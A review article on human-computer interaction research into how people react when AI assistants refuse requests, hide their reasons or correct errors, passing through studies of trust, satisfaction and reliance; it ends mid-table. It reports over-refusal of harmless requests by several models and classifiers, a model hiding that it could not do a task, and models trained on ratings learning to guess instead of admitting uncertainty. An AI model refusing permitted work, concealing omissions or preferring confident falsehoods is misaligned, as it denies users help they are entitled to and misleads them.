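# How people react when AI assistants refuse, withhold reasons or correct their own mistakes

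## What do refusal, opaque authority and self-correction mean, and how are reactions to them measured?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they are given. Assistants decline some requests, and sometimes give a wrong answer and then take it back. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, want to know whether people still trust the assistant after these events, think it treated them fairly, and keep following its advice.

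Suppose a dog owner asks an assistant how much of a common antihistamine is safe for a 12-kilogram dog, and the assistant replies only, "I can't help with that." Now suppose a student asks whether 1900 was a leap year, and the assistant says yes. When the student doubts the answer, the assistant admits its mistake and explains that 1900 was not a leap year because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

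The student ends up with a right answer and the dog owner gets none, but HCI researchers study both cases as breakdowns, points where a conversation stops working and someone has to repair it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) lists obstructive refusals alongside misread intentions, vague replies and hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model produces. The dog owner has to rephrase, look elsewhere or give up. The student had to notice the error and point it out, and now has to decide how much to trust the next answer.

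### Kinds of refusal

A refusal is a response in which an assistant does not do what the user asked, either because it cannot or because a rule forbids it. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) used this division to sort refusals from public datasets for training assistants into 16 categories. The "cannot" categories cover missing skills, missing information (such as events after the training data ends), formats the assistant cannot handle (such as pictures for a text-only model) and requests that make no sense. The "should not" categories cover legal limits, privacy, dangerous information, explicit content and instructions from the developer who set up the assistant.

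The two branches overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory picture has both kinds of reason to decline, and von Recum and colleagues gave up on making their categories mutually exclusive. Everyday wording makes the two even harder to tell apart. "I can't help with that" could mean that the assistant has no reliable figure for dogs, or that its developer has barred it from giving doses.

Refusals also differ in what comes with them. The dog owner got a bare refusal, with no reason and no alternative. An explained refusal gives a reason ("I'm not allowed to give doses for animals"), which may or may not be the true one. A redirecting refusal offers an alternative or refers the user elsewhere, such as to a vet's telephone line. The assistant might also give a partial answer, such as a few paragraphs on antihistamines in dogs with no dose. A partial answer is undisclosed when the assistant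 doesn't say it is holding something back, and the user may then take it for the best answer available.

*Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a post by the American research institute Ai2, uses "noncompliance" for responses ranging from flat refusal to an answer with a disclaimer. When Ai2 asked GPT-4 to draw a diagram of the human nervous system, it wrote a description instead and did not mention that it could not draw. The post also describes over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless or answerable request, such as when a model declines to explain "How to break into the car detailing business?" because the words resemble a question about stealing cars.

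### Opaque authority

A "will not" refusal involves a decision by a developer, a regulator, or the business that put the assistant on its website. "Opaque authority" here means the power to decide what a user may have when the user cannot see the reason, cannot see who made the decision, or has no way to object. The term is not standard in HCI. Any one of these three conditions can occur without the others. For example, an assistant may cite a company policy by name but offer the user nobody to complain to.

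El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes first-hand a refusal whose reason and source were both hidden. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise a published article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, citing "blocked content". It did not say who had blocked the content or why, and gave a fuller reason only after more prompting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the same material. El Touny found that the refusal fitted three of von Recum's categories at once: a developer's block, dangerous information and graphic content. The essay shows how much a user has to guess when an assistant withholds its reasons, but it covers only one person's experience and does not show how common such refusals are.

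The third part, the chance to object, is called contestability, which means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered. Most users can at least rephrase a refused request, and that sometimes works. El Touny also collected a case in which ChatGPT refused a question about American AI policy on safety grounds and then answered a reworded version. But rewording a request doesn't get the original decision reconsidered, and the user doesn't learn why the first wording failed.

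### Repair, and why people treat software socially

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in fine detail, use "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) gave the classic account in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They chose "repair" over "correction" because much repair involves no mistake, as when a speaker hunts for a name, and many audible mistakes go uncorrected.

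Their main step was to separate who starts a repair from who completes it. In one recording, Ken asks whether Al is here today and Dan answers yes. Roger asks, "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was." Roger started that repair, and Dan, whose answer caused the trouble, completed it. In another recording, a speaker tries to remember a man's first name and the listener supplies it, so the speaker starts the repair and the listener completes it. One person may also do both, and some attempts fail.

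The leap-year exchange has the same form as Dan's because the student started the repair and the assistant completed it. The assistant would have done both if it had caught the slip by itself, and the student would have done both by writing back with the rule about 400. In research on assistants, self-correction means any case in which the assistant fixes its own error, whether or not the user pointed it out first. It is called collaborative self-correction when the user and assistant share the work of flagging, checking and fixing the error.

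Schegloff and colleagues found self-correction "vastly more common" than correction by others, which they attributed to how people take turns in conversation. Speakers get the first chances to correct themselves, during their own turn or just after it. Others mostly wait for the next turn, and then often say only "Huh?" or "Who?", which leaves the correction to the original speaker. "Preference" in the paper's title is a technical term for this pattern and makes no claim about what people want, so the 1977 paper does not show that users will think better of an assistant that catches its own errors. The findings also apply only loosely to chatbots, because an assistant that delivers a finished reply with an error in it has already missed the early chances to correct it, and the user often has to start the repair.

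HCI researchers have mostly adopted the half of this account that concerns the machine. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) makes this point about an often-cited 2019 experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, which asked people to choose among eight ways a chatbot could respond to a breakdown. In that experiment, offering the user a set of options was among the most helpful responses.

People can apply the rules of human talk to software. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers. It describes this habit as mindless, meaning that people follow the social script without considering whether it fits. In one well-known experiment, people were polite to a computer, rating its performance more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when a different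 computer or a paper form did. The effect held even for a plain text display, so it does not require a fluent modern assistant.

When people react to a computer, they may be responding to the machine itself or to the people who programmed it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested these two accounts by giving all participants an identical session but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The distinction matters particularly for refusals, because a user who is told "I can't help with that" could be annoyed with the assistant, its programmers or others responsible for it.

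### Trust, satisfaction and reliance

If people treat assistants socially, then theories of trust between people are a reasonable place to start. The most widely used comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Three judgements about the other party feed that willingness:

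- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. Someone may trust a colleague with the accounts and not with an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is the belief that the other party keeps to principles that you find acceptable. Someone who sticks consistently to bad principles does not qualify.

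The three can vary separately. In the paper's example, a junior employee may not confide a mistake to an honest and highly skilled mentor if they see no sign that the mentor cares what happens to them. A person's general readiness to trust also matters, most of all before they have any evidence to go on. Predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust that boss with bad news.

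Under this model, an assistant's "cannot" refusal would put its ability in question, while an unexplained "will not" might raise doubts about its benevolence or integrity. (Research on trust repair, meaning anything done to restore trust after a failure, similarly distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity.) But the definition applies to a party that people perceive as acting of its own will, and it is an open question how far users see assistants that way.

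Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the machine's output or checking it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because time pressure, workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. Satisfaction, meaning how content someone is with the exchange, is separate from both. Someone can enjoy a friendly chat and ignore the advice, or rely on a system they dislike because there is no other.

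People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Lee and See recommend calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

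An invented example shows why the difference matters. A pharmacy clerk asks an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 80 correctly. Rejecting an answer means acting on the opposite one, so the clerk decides correctly by following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The clerk is wary at first, but after the developer makes the assistant's manner warmer and changes nothing else, the clerk's trust rating rises from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. A colleague distrusts the assistant throughout.

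| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Gap in following, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, wary | 76 | 5 | 76 + 15 = 91 | 95% − 25% = 70 points |
| Clerk, after the warmer manner | 80 | 18 | 80 + 2 = 82 | 100% − 90% = 10 points |
| Distrustful colleague | 40 | 2 | 40 + 18 = 58 | 50% − 10% = 40 points |

The clerk now trusts the assistant more and probably likes it more, but makes nine more wrong decisions in every hundred. A questionnaire on trust or satisfaction would make the redesign look like a success.

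The last column shows calibrated trust, which *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) measures as the share of correct advice that people follow minus the share of incorrect advice that they follow. Lee and See use "calibrated trust" differently, and in their vocabulary this is a measure of reliance because it counts decisions, not attitudes. The measure gives right and wrong advice equal weight even when the assistant is right four times out of five, so the distrustful colleague scores 40 points and the trusting clerk only 10, although the colleague makes far worse decisions.

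Wadhwa's own data include a case similar to the clerk's. In the study, 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan saw four versions of a health chatbot with the same content in different voices. Their favourite, which gave advice through stories about fellow health workers, won 53 of its 61 head-to-head comparisons. Participants were willing to follow 90% of its wrong advice on routine questions and all of it on contested ones. A version in the formal voice of the health department won only 11 comparisons, and participants were willing to follow 9% of its wrong advice on routine questions and 7% on contested ones. Each percentage is based on only 11 to 20 judgements, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the two voices is still very wide.

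Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also conclude from a review of 22 experiments that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They found that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance, which makes studies' results hard to compare. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, offer a reason for the mismatch between trust and appropriate reliance. They argue, without new data, that fluent and polite conversation produces trust regardless of how well the system has performed.

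### Four ways to study reactions

In **rated scenarios**, participants read or watch an exchange and then rate it or say what they would do. This is the clearest way to test whether a particular phrase matters, because the researcher can change that phrase and keep everything else the same. Wadhwa and colleagues used still images of chats because a live model might word its answers differently each time, and a slow reply can itself lower trust. Scenarios are less realistic than live conversations, since participants don't need the answer and can't argue back.

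In live-interaction studies, participants use a working system or one that a researcher controls. In the usual design, which comes from older research on human advice, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts switching from a correct answer to wrong advice as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice after a wrong answer as under-reliance. When the first answer and the advice agree, the design can't show whether the person relied on the advice. Live studies can also track trust over time. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured trust repeatedly before and after a robot's refusal, so it could separate the initial drop from the recovery. It had only 19 people in each condition, and small samples are common where each session takes a researcher's time. Participants are also usually novices, as they were in 20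 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

**Preference votes on real chats.** On sites such as Chatbot Arena, users put their own question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The requests are real and there are a great many votes. Developers also use such votes as training data. A vote records which reply a user preferred, but not why or whether the preference was wise, a limit that the Rajasthan results illustrate. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, add that these evaluations typically cover single turns or short exchanges, so they miss what happens when an assistant refuses three times in a row. They instead had a language model play the user in long, increasingly heated conversations. This shows where assistants go wrong, but not whether real users would lose trust in them.

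**Interviews** let people explain in their own words what a reply meant to them. In the Rajasthan study, one health worker recalled noticing a wrong answer because the official style made her slow down and compare it with what she knew, a detail that a rating scale would not have captured. Interviews cannot show how common a reaction is, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that influenced them at the time.

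### Reading the numbers

Most of these studies use rating scales, on which people mark how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this assistant", commonly from 1 to 7. An effect size measures how large a difference is. A common version, Cohen's d, divides the gap between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. In the Rajasthan study, for example, whether advice was correct made a great difference when it came in the health department's voice but hardly any when it came through a fellow worker's story. A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. On routine questions in that study, the odds that a health worker would follow advice were 3.9 times as high when it was correct, with a 95% interval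 from 1.7 to 9.1, so correctness clearly mattered, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

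## How do people react to a refusal with and without a reason?

People dislike bare refusals more than refusals that come with a reason or a suggestion. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled comparison, reports two studies. One covered requests beyond a model's technical abilities (the "cannot" branch described above), and the other covered requests that policies restrict (the "should not" branch). Together they compared four styles of denial. The baseline denial was brief and gave no reason, the factual one cited a limitation, the opinionated one passed judgement on the request, and the diverting one steered the user towards something else.

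For example, the dog owner who asked about antihistamines might read "I can't help with that" (baseline), "I have no reliable dosing data for dogs" (factual), "You shouldn't be asking a chatbot about medicine for an animal" (opinionated) or "A vet's phone line can give you a dose for your dog's weight" (diverting).

Participants found the baseline denials more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. The low scores for usefulness and relevance are unsurprising, since a brief denial contains nothing to use, but the scores for frustration and appropriateness suggest that people also minded the manner of the refusal. That fits Nass and Moon's account of people applying the rules of human conversation to computers, since a shop assistant who answered a question with only "I can't help with that" would seem rude.

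This comparison doesn't show which feature of a refusal helps. A baseline denial is shorter than the others, gives no reason and offers no next step, and any of these could explain its poor ratings. The diverting style offers an alternative, so people may have liked it for that extra help and cared little about the explanation.

### Votes on real chats

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) looked for the same dislike outside the laboratory, in users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Of the 57,477 comparisons in the dataset, Pasch kept the 49,938 in which the user sent a single message, so that each vote concerned one reply from each model.

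To find the refusals, Pasch first searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and labelled 3,500 of the replies from the matching comparisons by hand. Pasch then used these labels to train a smaller language model, which sorted all the replies into five kinds. An ethical refusal declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, and a technical refusal declines because the model lacks the ability or information. An ethical or technical disclaimer mentions the same kind of concern but still attempts the task. Everything else counts as a normal answer. On replies held back for testing, the trained model agreed with Pasch's labels 88% of the time, so the counts contain some errors.

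| Kind of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users could declare a tie, so even normal answers won only 36% of the time. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. After Pasch adjusted for the models competing, the length of both replies and the type of reply the other model gave, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Disclaimers lowered it much less, which fits what Zheng, Hu and colleagues found about partial answers in *Let Them Down Easy!*

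Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones in the votes. Before looking at the votes, Pasch had set out arguments for either result. Ethical refusals might do better because they look responsible, while a technical refusal looks like incompetence. They might do worse because users treat the model as a conversation partner and feel that it is moralising about their motives.

Ethical refusals may also fare worse than technical ones because they less often give a reason. In Pasch's example of a technical refusal, the model responds to a question about the price of gold by saying that it has no access to real-time data. In the example of an ethical refusal, it responds to a question about hacking with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which gives no reason. If this pattern is common, some of the extra penalty on ethical refusals is due to the missing explanation. The five labels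 do not record whether a refusal gave a reason, so the votes cannot separate the effect of a missing explanation from the effect of refusing on ethical grounds.

Pasch did measure two features of wording, one of which was length. Among ethical refusals, an increase in length of one standard deviation (a measure of how much replies typically vary) went with a win rate 9 points higher. But longer replies in general also won more often, by about 8 points per standard deviation, so much of the benefit may come from a general preference for long replies rather than for refusals that explain themselves. Among technical refusals, the effect of length was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

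The other feature was how closely the refusal matched the user's message in meaning, as scored by text-comparison software. A refusal that mentions the topic scores higher than a stock apology. An increase of one standard deviation in this score raised the win rate by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 points for technical ones. These effects are small compared with the penalty for refusing at all.

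How users react to a refusal also depends on the request. Pasch ran the messages behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which automatically checks for content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The filter flagged 30% of them. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged messages and 7% on unflagged ones, such as edgy jokes or cheating in video games. Users may have accepted a refusal more readily when they could see the need for it. However, these are raw percentages, and a rival model is also more likely to refuse a flagged message, which makes its response easier to beat. Ties were also more common on flagged messages, at 45% against 38%.

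Pasch also breaks the flagged messages down by topic. Refusals of hateful or illegal requests had higher win rates (15% to 17%) than refusals of sexual or violent ones (5%). These figures are weak evidence because some groups are very small, with only 41 hateful messages, and the paper gives exactly the same win, loss and tie rates for the 42 sexual messages as for the 234 violent ones, which looks like a copying error.

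These votes are useful because the questions were real. But a voter sees a refusal next to a rival reply, usually a full answer, while an ordinary user sees only the refusal. The votes also cover single messages, so they don't show whether people go on to rephrase the request, argue or leave. Arena users choose to spend time comparing chatbots, so they may be more impatient with safety rules than most people. They also voted in 2025 or earlier, on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to model a longer-term effect. They point out that refusals can influence which model people use and whether they send risky requests at all.

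### Rare refusals, frequent refusals and wrong answers

When an assistant doesn't know something and doesn't refuse, it often gives a wrong answer. People also get refusals mixed in with ordinary replies, and their patience may depend on how many refusals they have already had. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 American adults that took both points into account.

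Each participant read 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and physics. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beforehand to prepare a correct answer, a deliberate hallucination and a refusal for every question. When the participant clicked, one of these appeared letter by letter, as if the system were typing it. The bare refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question", with "I am" in the Gemini version. The explained refusal added that the system either couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

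The study had five groups of about 120 people. One group received no refusals, two groups received 2 and two received 4. In each pair, one group received reasons for the refusals and the other did not. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each reply, and also rated the accuracy of every reply that was not a refusal.

| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Refusals | Satisfaction with the refusals | Average satisfaction over all 18 replies |
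|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – | 3.38 |
| Rare, bare | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 | about 3.1 |
| Rare, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Frequent, bare | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 | about 2.9 |
| Frequent, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 | about 2.9 |

(The three figures marked "about" are estimates. They assume that people were as satisfied with the remaining answers as the group without refusals, and Nahar and colleagues found that satisfaction with answers did not differ between groups.)

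Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, hallucinations scored about three quarters of a point lower, and refusals scored an average of 1.9 points below the two kinds of answer. Participants preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they noticed something wrong with the hallucinations, which they rated 0.8 points less accurate than correct answers.

The average accuracy rating over correct and false answers together was 3.5, which puts the hallucinations at about 3.1, the middle of the scale. Participants suspected the false answers more than the true ones but on the whole did not recognize them as false, so the result does not mean that people knowingly chose falsehoods. Participants also never had to act on the answers, and an answer that might be right is worth more than no answer to someone who will never have to act on it. They rated each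 reply separately and did not have to choose between a hallucination and a refusal.

The result still matters for training, because a model trained on ratings like these would learn to guess. In an example from Nahar and colleagues, someone asks what the capital of Pennsylvania was in 1850. That person may doubt the wrong answer "State College" and still rate it above an admission of uncertainty.

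When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised people's satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. A statistical test confirmed that reasons helped more when refusals were rare. Even with a reason, satisfaction with rare refusals was low, and much lower than satisfaction with false answers.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but cannot make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. Seeing the same reasons again could also explain the result. People with two refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while people with four saw each twice, in the same words. A reason that seems specific at first may sound like a stock phrase when repeated. To separate the effect of more refusals from that of repeated reasons, a researcher would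 have to give some participants four refusals with four different reasons.

Over the whole session, the number of refusals affected satisfaction more than whether they came with reasons. Adding reasons to two rare refusals raised a participant's average satisfaction over 18 replies by less than a tenth of a point (0.68 × 2 ÷ 18). Replacing two answers with unexplained refusals lowered it by about a quarter of a point. In this setting, answering two more questions would therefore raise satisfaction about three times as much as explaining two refusals. But half the answers in the experiment were false, which is a reason not to make satisfaction the only goal.

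Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant gains credibility for its other answers by sometimes refusing. Participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered, and they didn't think the refusing systems were more confident in their answers. Participants were right not to give these answers more credit, because the researchers had rotated the refusals across the questions and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A refusal therefore gave no information about the quality of the other answers. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice an assistant that refused exactly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

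At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. These ratings did not differ reliably between the five groups. People strongly disliked the individual refusals but judged the system much as they would have without them. Two or four refusals in a 17-minute session may not be enough to change a general impression, particularly when participants lose nothing as a result.

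People with a high **need for cognitive closure** want definite answers and are uncomfortable with ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this personality trait before the session with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". They expected people high in the trait to be especially dissatisfied with each refusal, but the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost the same at every level of the trait.

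People with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the average) gave the system that never refused an overall rating 0.41 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the systems that sometimes refused. People with an average or low need showed no reliable difference. Those with a high need were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. Because the people who most favour an assistant that always answers are also somewhat more exposed to its mistakes, Nahar and colleagues advise developers not to lower the standard for answering to please them. They suggest fuller explanations and clearer next steps instead.

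This experiment tested only "cannot" refusals of harmless questions, so it doesn't show how people react to repeated refusals on policy grounds, which Pasch's vote data suggest they dislike more.

### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

The experiment's two refusal rates were 2 in 18 (11%) and 4 in 18 (22%). Nahar and colleagues based the higher rate on a published test in which the model Qwen2-VL fully refused 23% of harmless requests. They also cite a test of factual questions in which the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 hallucinated least when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

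The best sources on newer models are system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models describe over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, as rare in most areas. Anthropic reported "very low rates" of it for Claude Fable 5 on requests touching its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity, and put Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. But on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, while refusing malicious ones much more reliably.

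These statements are about the model itself, but Fable models also come with classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous uses and can block a request the model would have answered. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report in The Register on users' complaints, the company said the classifiers step in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct interventions as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a rate of over-refusal. It also counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests.

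The average also doesn't show the large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, gives results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

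Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards. In the system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It wrote that the safeguards would still block some harmless or borderline uses, because the model's greater skill in cybersecurity called for a wider safety margin, and that they were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos, the same underlying model without Fable's restrictions.

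Someone who asks for recipes and help with letters may therefore go weeks without a refusal, while a microbiologist may get several in an afternoon. If Nahar's results also apply to refusals on safety grounds, a sentence of explanation would somewhat help the person who is rarely refused, but it would help the microbiologist very little. The microbiologist would gain more from access to a less restricted model.

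### Which reasons people accept

Nahar's participants reacted the same way to both reasons they saw, which were short, neutral and similar. A study of creative writers used longer, more provocative reasons, and the writers disagreed sharply about them.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, studied whether refusals could help writers by prompting them to reflect on when to use AI at all. They asked 22 writers aged 20 to 33 to each bring three ordinary requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. The writers first saw a chatbot running on GPT-4o carry out these requests, and then the researchers instructed it to refuse them. Each writer read at least 18 refusals, in a standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical tone. In one version, the chatbot first asked why the writer wanted the help and then refused anyway.

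Every refusal contained three of the styles that Wester and colleagues had compared. The factual part explained that an AI lacks the human experience the task calls for. The opinionated part explained why asking an AI for this was inappropriate. The diverting part gave three alternatives, such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting, with a benefit of each.

The writers largely agreed that they wanted both an explanation and alternatives. This supports the view that an explanation helps the writer understand the refusal, while an alternative gives them a way to continue. They agreed much less on what the explanation should say. Writers who regarded the AI as a tool preferred a factual explanation and found an opinionated one "scolding", while some who wanted a sympathetic collaborator found the opinionated kind "caring". A few enjoyed outright criticism, which made them want to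 prove the chatbot wrong.

Writers' reactions also depended on the task. They saw little point in a refusal to look up a fact or correct grammar, which they considered technical jobs that software should do. They were more willing to accept a refusal to invent a plot or finish a story, which many already felt they should do themselves. One writer had been ready to make small changes to whatever the AI produced, but after a refusal decided to look for more varied experiences to draw on first. Another said a refusal would spoil the enjoyment when the writer already knew how to do the task.

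Qin and colleagues counted a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to reflect on using AI and did not simply want to get round the refusal. Accepting a refusal in this sense is different from being satisfied with it, and the interviews do not show that anyone wrote better or relied less on AI afterwards. The writers also knew that the refusals were part of a study, and could go back to a normal chatbot when it ended. Since every refusal contained both kinds of explanation and the alternatives, we can't tell from the study how any part would have fared alone. The interviews add to the ratings an account of why a reason can backfire. An explanation that contains a judgement shows users how the assistant regards them, and some would rather have had only the facts. Pasch suggested the same reason for why ethical refusals were unpopular.

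### Trust after a refusal

The chatbot studies measured frustration, votes, satisfaction and willingness to reflect, but not trust. The best evidence on trust comes from *When Robots Say No*, in which 38 people played a computer firefighting game with a simulated robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. About halfway through the game, the player called the robot and it declined to come.

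The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy." It told the other half that it couldn't come yet because it had to help someone out of the building first. The robot was in fact helping someone in both versions of the game, though neither group could see it. It came to help the players after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

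| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

At first, the reason made almost no difference, and trust fell by more than three points in both groups. Trust later returned nearly to its old level among players who had heard the reason, but only halfway among the others. The researchers suggest that people react emotionally at first and weigh the reason afterwards. If so, a study that asks for a rating straight after a refusal, as most do, would miss most of a reason's effect on trust.

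The same study's second measure, a 20-question trust scale that players filled in before and after the game, is less encouraging. The average score fell by 6.4 points among those who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.8 among those who heard the reason. These falls are nearly the same size, and the second only just missed statistical significance, so the researchers' emphasis on the first being significant is no evidence that the two differ. With 19 people in each group, the true benefit at the end of the game could also be much smaller or larger than the 1.7 points observed.

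The robot's situation was more favourable than a chatbot's often is. It had an excellent reason for refusing, only postponed its help, and then worked alongside the player for the rest of the game. A chatbot that refuses on policy grounds usually doesn't provide the answer half a minute later. The robot's reason may have helped players see its later good conduct as that of a loyal teammate. Consistent with this, ratings on single questions about whether the robot had integrity and acted as part of the team rose in the group given the reason and fell in the other group.

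There is much less evidence about chatbots themselves. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, three of the 13 items in the overall rating asked whether the system was trustworthy, believable and reliable. Participants tended to answer all 13 similarly, so the researchers averaged them into a single score, which would have made a separate effect on trust hard to detect. Neither refusals nor reasons reliably changed that score. However, reasons did make people view AI refusals in general less negatively, according to an exploratory question at the end.

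A reason therefore makes an occasional refusal less unpleasant, and offering an alternative probably helps at least as much. It is unclear whether giving a reason also preserves trust in a chatbot. One small robot study suggests that it does, but one large chatbot experiment found no change in a broader rating. Even less is known about reliance, because none of these studies tested whether people followed the assistant's next piece of advice after a refusal, or checked it more carefully.

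## Do people prefer a partial answer to an open refusal?

An assistant that won't give users what they asked for can still tell them something about the subject. Zheng and colleagues found that people much prefer such a partial answer to an open refusal, even one with a reason. But people in the experiment were not told that the answers were incomplete, so they may have liked them partly because they did not notice that anything was missing.

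### The experiment

The researchers wanted to know whether people's reasons for asking affect how they react to a refusal. They used 20 neutral requests on privacy, false information, dangerous topics and offensive language, and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, someone asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone was either helping a relative get back family photos and messages or trying to expose another person's private conversations. The 480 participants, all recruited online in the United States, read the motive and imagined it was their own. Each rated the replies to eight requests, which gave 3,840 ratings.

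GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to every request in advance. The examples here are invented to fit the paper's definitions.

| Kind of reply | Example: "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because it could expose someone's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to recover messages, but I can suggest ways to back up a phone." |
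| Partial answer | "Deleted messages can sometimes be recovered. It depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed." |
| Full answer | "Look in the 'recently deleted' folder first. If they aren't there, restore the phone from a backup made before the deletion, as follows..." |

Each participant saw four full answers and one example of each other kind of reply. Zheng and colleagues count all these other kinds as refusals. The assistant answered the benign requests in full and refused the malicious ones for one group, and did the reverse for the other. After each reply, participants answered ten questions on seven-point scales.

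### What people preferred

The table shows how far each kind of refusal moved the ratings, in points, compared with a full answer.

| | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
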